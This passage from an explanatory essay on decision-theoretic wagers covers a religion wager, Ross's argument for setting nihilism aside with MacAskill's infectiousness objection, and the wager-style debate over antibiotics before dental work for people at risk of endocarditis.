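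Duncan's own main objection is that happiness based on a false belief may be worth less. Thomas Nagel described a man who enjoys the company of friends who mock him behind his back, and it is hard to believe he is as well off as he feels. If there is no god, the believer's religious happiness also rests on a mistake. Suppose her life contains 70 units of happiness, 10 of which come from her religious beliefs, and an unbeliever's contains 69. If happiness based on a false belief is worth a fifth less, her total falls to 68. Jordan can't avoid this reduction by saying that God may exist, because premise 2 concerns the case in which there is no god.

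The objection mostly doesn't apply to better health, as Duncan accepts, because someone who lives longer through churchgoing can spend the extra years on pleasures that have nothing to do with false beliefs. It doesn't apply to close friendships formed in a congregation either. But these benefits also seem the least likely to require belief.

Of the six conditions, Jordan's wager comes closest to meeting the one about cost, because regular attendance at services appears to do the average person more good than harm. His list of options is incomplete because it omits attending without believing, and the possibility of a god who favours unbelievers still violates the condition that believers fare no worse in any state. The evidence supports joining a congregation more strongly than it supports adopting its beliefs.

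### Setting nihilism aside

Jacob Ross proposes a wager about morality instead of God. Suppose you are deciding what to do and think nihilism may be true, so that no action is better or worse than any other. In *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, Ross (2006) argues that we should not base our actions on such a theory, however probable it is.

Suppose you can give $1,000 to famine relief or keep it. Your credence is 0.9 in nihilism and 0.1 in a moral theory on which giving is better by 50.

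| | Giving is better (0.1) | Nihilism is true (0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Give | 50 | 0 |
| Keep the money | 0 | 0 |

Giving weakly dominates keeping the money and has an expected value 5 higher. Raising your credence in nihilism shrinks this advantage but can't reverse it.

Ross's argument has two advantages over Pascal's. If there is no God, a believer has still given up her Sundays, but if nihilism is true and nothing is better than anything else, losing $1,000 is no worse than keeping it. Ross also asks you only to base your actions on a theory, which you can decide to do without believing that nihilism is false.

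But giving loses you nothing in the right-hand column only if nihilism denies every kind of value. Many people who doubt that morality is real still think they have reason to look after their own interests. On that view, if you give away $1,000 you lose a holiday you had reason to want, even if nothing is morally right or wrong. If the holiday is worth 10 to you, giving has an expected value of 5 − 9 = −4, because you lose the 10 for nothing in the nine cases out of ten where morality is an illusion. (The figure of 50 for the theory that favours giving already allows for the lost holiday.) The choice then depends on the probabilities and on how much you would give up, as in any wager with a finite reward.

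The table also needs more columns, because other moral theories may recommend keeping the money for your children. Setting nihilism aside does not help you choose between these theories. Ross compares both the probability of each theory and what he calls its *disparity*, the gap between the value of its best option and the average value of the others. If one theory has a probability of 0.2 and a disparity of 100, and another has 0.8 and 10, the products are 20 and 8, so the less probable theory should guide you. This method has the same weakness as a contest between heavens, since a theory can win by assigning higher stakes.

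In *The Infectiousness of Nihilism* (2013), William MacAskill challenges the treatment of nihilism itself. The zeros in the table mean that the two options are equally good if nihilism is true. But a nihilist may deny that the options have any value at all, and two things without a value are not equal in value, just as two colours, which have no weight, are not equally heavy. The right-hand cells are then undefined. The expected value of giving is (0.1 × 50) + (0.9 × undefined), which is also undefined, as is the expected value of keeping the money.

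A credence of one in a million in nihilism would have the same effect, which is why MacAskill calls nihilism infectious. He thinks incomparable options in general cause this problem for anyone who tries to include moral uncertainty in expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem as "Pascal's Revenge". If you reject the wager but give a tiny credence to Pascal's premises, including the infinite reward, then every act that might lead you to God still has infinite expected utility for you.

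Ross can avoid the infection by leaving out any theory that doesn't rank the options you face. MacAskill objects that the principle behind this conflicts with more plausible principles of rationality and leads to preference cycles. To see how a cycle can arise, suppose you divide your credence equally among three theories, each of which compares only two of the options A, B and C.

| Theory | Its only verdict |
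|---|---|
| First | A is better than B |
| Second | B is better than C |
| Third | C is better than A |

If someone offers you A or B, you ignore the second and third theories and choose A. You choose B over C, and C over A, by the same method. You would therefore pay a small sum to swap B for A, another to swap A for C and another to swap C for B, and end up with B again.

One reply is to exclude only theories that never rank any options. Nihilism would then always be excluded, so it could not create a cycle by counting in some choices but not others. But a theory that ranked one trivial pair of options and nothing else would have to be included, and it would make nearly every other comparison undefined.

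Another reply is to fill both undefined cells with the same number, whatever it is. Nihilism gives no reason to put a higher number in one cell than in the other, and the number cancels when you compare the options, so giving is still better by 5. A strict nihilist will object that this treats the options as equal, and she denies that they are. But if she is right, no choice is a mistake, so treating them as equal isn't one either.

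That defence works for complete nihilism, but not for a theory on which, say, a friendship and a career are both valuable but can't be compared. Such a theory doesn't imply that they are equal, so we have no reason to put the same number in their cells. Ross's wager is therefore strongest when it is aimed only at complete nihilism. Your choice doesn't affect which moral theory is true, acting on a theory is within your power, and if nothing has value, no choice can leave you worse off. This is enough to justify ignoring complete nihilism, but not to show which moral theory you should act on.

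### Antibiotics before dental work

Infective endocarditis is an infection of the heart valves, sometimes caused by bacteria that enter the blood from the mouth. *New evidence calls into question NICE's endocarditis prevention guidance* (Thornhill, Prendergast and colleagues, 2024) reports that 15–20% of patients die during their first hospital stay and another 10–15% within a year. For decades, dentists gave antibiotics to patients with vulnerable hearts before procedures such as extractions. In 2008 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidelines in England, recommended against this practice, partly because nobody had shown that it worked.

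Some cardiologists wanted to keep giving antibiotics as a precaution. Shaw and Conway (2010), in *Pascal’s Wager, Infective Endocarditis and the “No-lose” Philosophy in Medicine*, compare the cardiologists' reasoning with Pascal's. The antibiotic may save the life of a patient who would otherwise develop endocarditis, and it supposedly does no harm to a patient who would not.

But antibiotics can cause anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Shaw and Conway cite an estimate that giving antibiotics to 10 million people with heart conditions would prevent 119 cases of endocarditis and cause 200 deaths from anaphylaxis. About three in ten of those 119 people would have died of the infection within a year, so the antibiotics would prevent about 36 deaths and cause 200.

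Heavy use of antibiotics also breeds resistant bacteria, a harm that falls mostly on other people, so a table of one patient's outcomes leaves it out. Shaw and Conway add that brushing your teeth also puts bacteria into your blood, and ask whether the cardiologists would prescribe antibiotics before brushing. Their claim about cost is weaker, because the figure they cite, up to $95 million for each case prevented, comes from a study of feverish children who needed urinary catheters, not of dental patients.

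Both sides also use faulty decision tables. The table that Shaw and Conway attribute to the cardiologists has the columns "no endocarditis" and "endocarditis develops", but the antibiotic is meant to change which of these happens. Shaw and Conway's own table, for a patient who is either "lucky" or "unlucky", lists anaphylaxis or endocarditis as the bad results of treatment and endocarditis alone as the bad result of refusing. They expect most patients who see it to refuse treatment, but the table doesn't show that treatment might make endocarditis less likely.

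The choice can't affect whether the antibiotic would prevent an infection, cause a fatal reaction or make no difference, so these can serve as the states. As with a rewarding god and a hostile one, the answer then depends on how common the first two states are and the stakes in each. With 119 people in the first state and 200 in the second, treatment is a bad bet unless an infection is at least 1.7 times as bad as death.

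Later evidence has changed both numbers. Thornhill and colleagues explain that the estimate of 20 deaths per million, which NICE also used, came from data published in 1968 and 1984 on penicillins of every type and dose. Researchers found no deaths in about three million prescriptions of the single dose of amoxicillin that dentists use. If no deaths occur in *n* cases, the true rate is very unlikely to exceed 3/*n*, which here is one in a million. Ten million doses would then cause at most about 10 deaths, fewer than the 36 they might prevent.

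It is harder to establish whether the antibiotics prevent any infections. NICE (2024) reviewed the evidence after a coroner raised the case of a 79-year-old patient who developed endocarditis following an extraction without antibiotics. A combined analysis of four observational studies found that high-risk patients, such as those with artificial heart valves or previous endocarditis, had a 59% lower risk of endocarditis if they took antibiotics before invasive dental work. But a Cochrane review, which accepted only one small study, found no significant effect, and Swedish researchers could not confirm that patients with endocarditis had had more dental procedures than others. In observational studies, patients who get antibiotics may also differ in other ways from those who don't.

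NICE estimates that about 400,000 people are at high risk and that 261 of them develop endocarditis each year. It attributes around 5% of these cases, or about 13 a year, to invasive dental procedures. If antibiotics prevented 59% of those 13 cases, they would save about two lives a year. If allergic reactions kill no more than one person per million doses, each high-risk patient would need at least five or six doses a year before the reactions killed as many people as the antibiotics saved. Thornhill and colleagues, whose research provides much of the evidence in favour of antibiotics, think that they could prevent between 41 and 261 cases a year.

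Treating high-risk patients is therefore reasonable if the antibiotics work at all well. But the case for it depends on the odds, and several conditions for a free wager are still not met. Treatment has side effects, contributes to resistance, and may be worse than doing nothing for a few patients. The drug also matters, since clindamycin, an alternative to amoxicillin, did more harm than good in NICE's 2015 model.

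Guidelines have moved toward the cardiologists' view, but only for some patients. In 2023 the European Society of Cardiology strengthened its recommendation of antibiotics for high-risk patients having invasive dental work. Peakin (2026), in *Change in infective endocarditis prevention guidance announced*, reports that NICE now recommends that dentists offer antibiotics to all high-risk patients before extractions or oral surgery, and consider them for other procedures that disturb the gums or the roots of the teeth. For patients at moderate risk, such as people with pacemakers, the Scottish Dental Clinical Effectiveness Programme (SDCEP), in *Management of patients at high and moderate risk of infective endocarditis*, tells dentists to discuss the benefits and harms of antibiotics, and to explain that they don't recommend them because there is no evidence that these patients would benefit.
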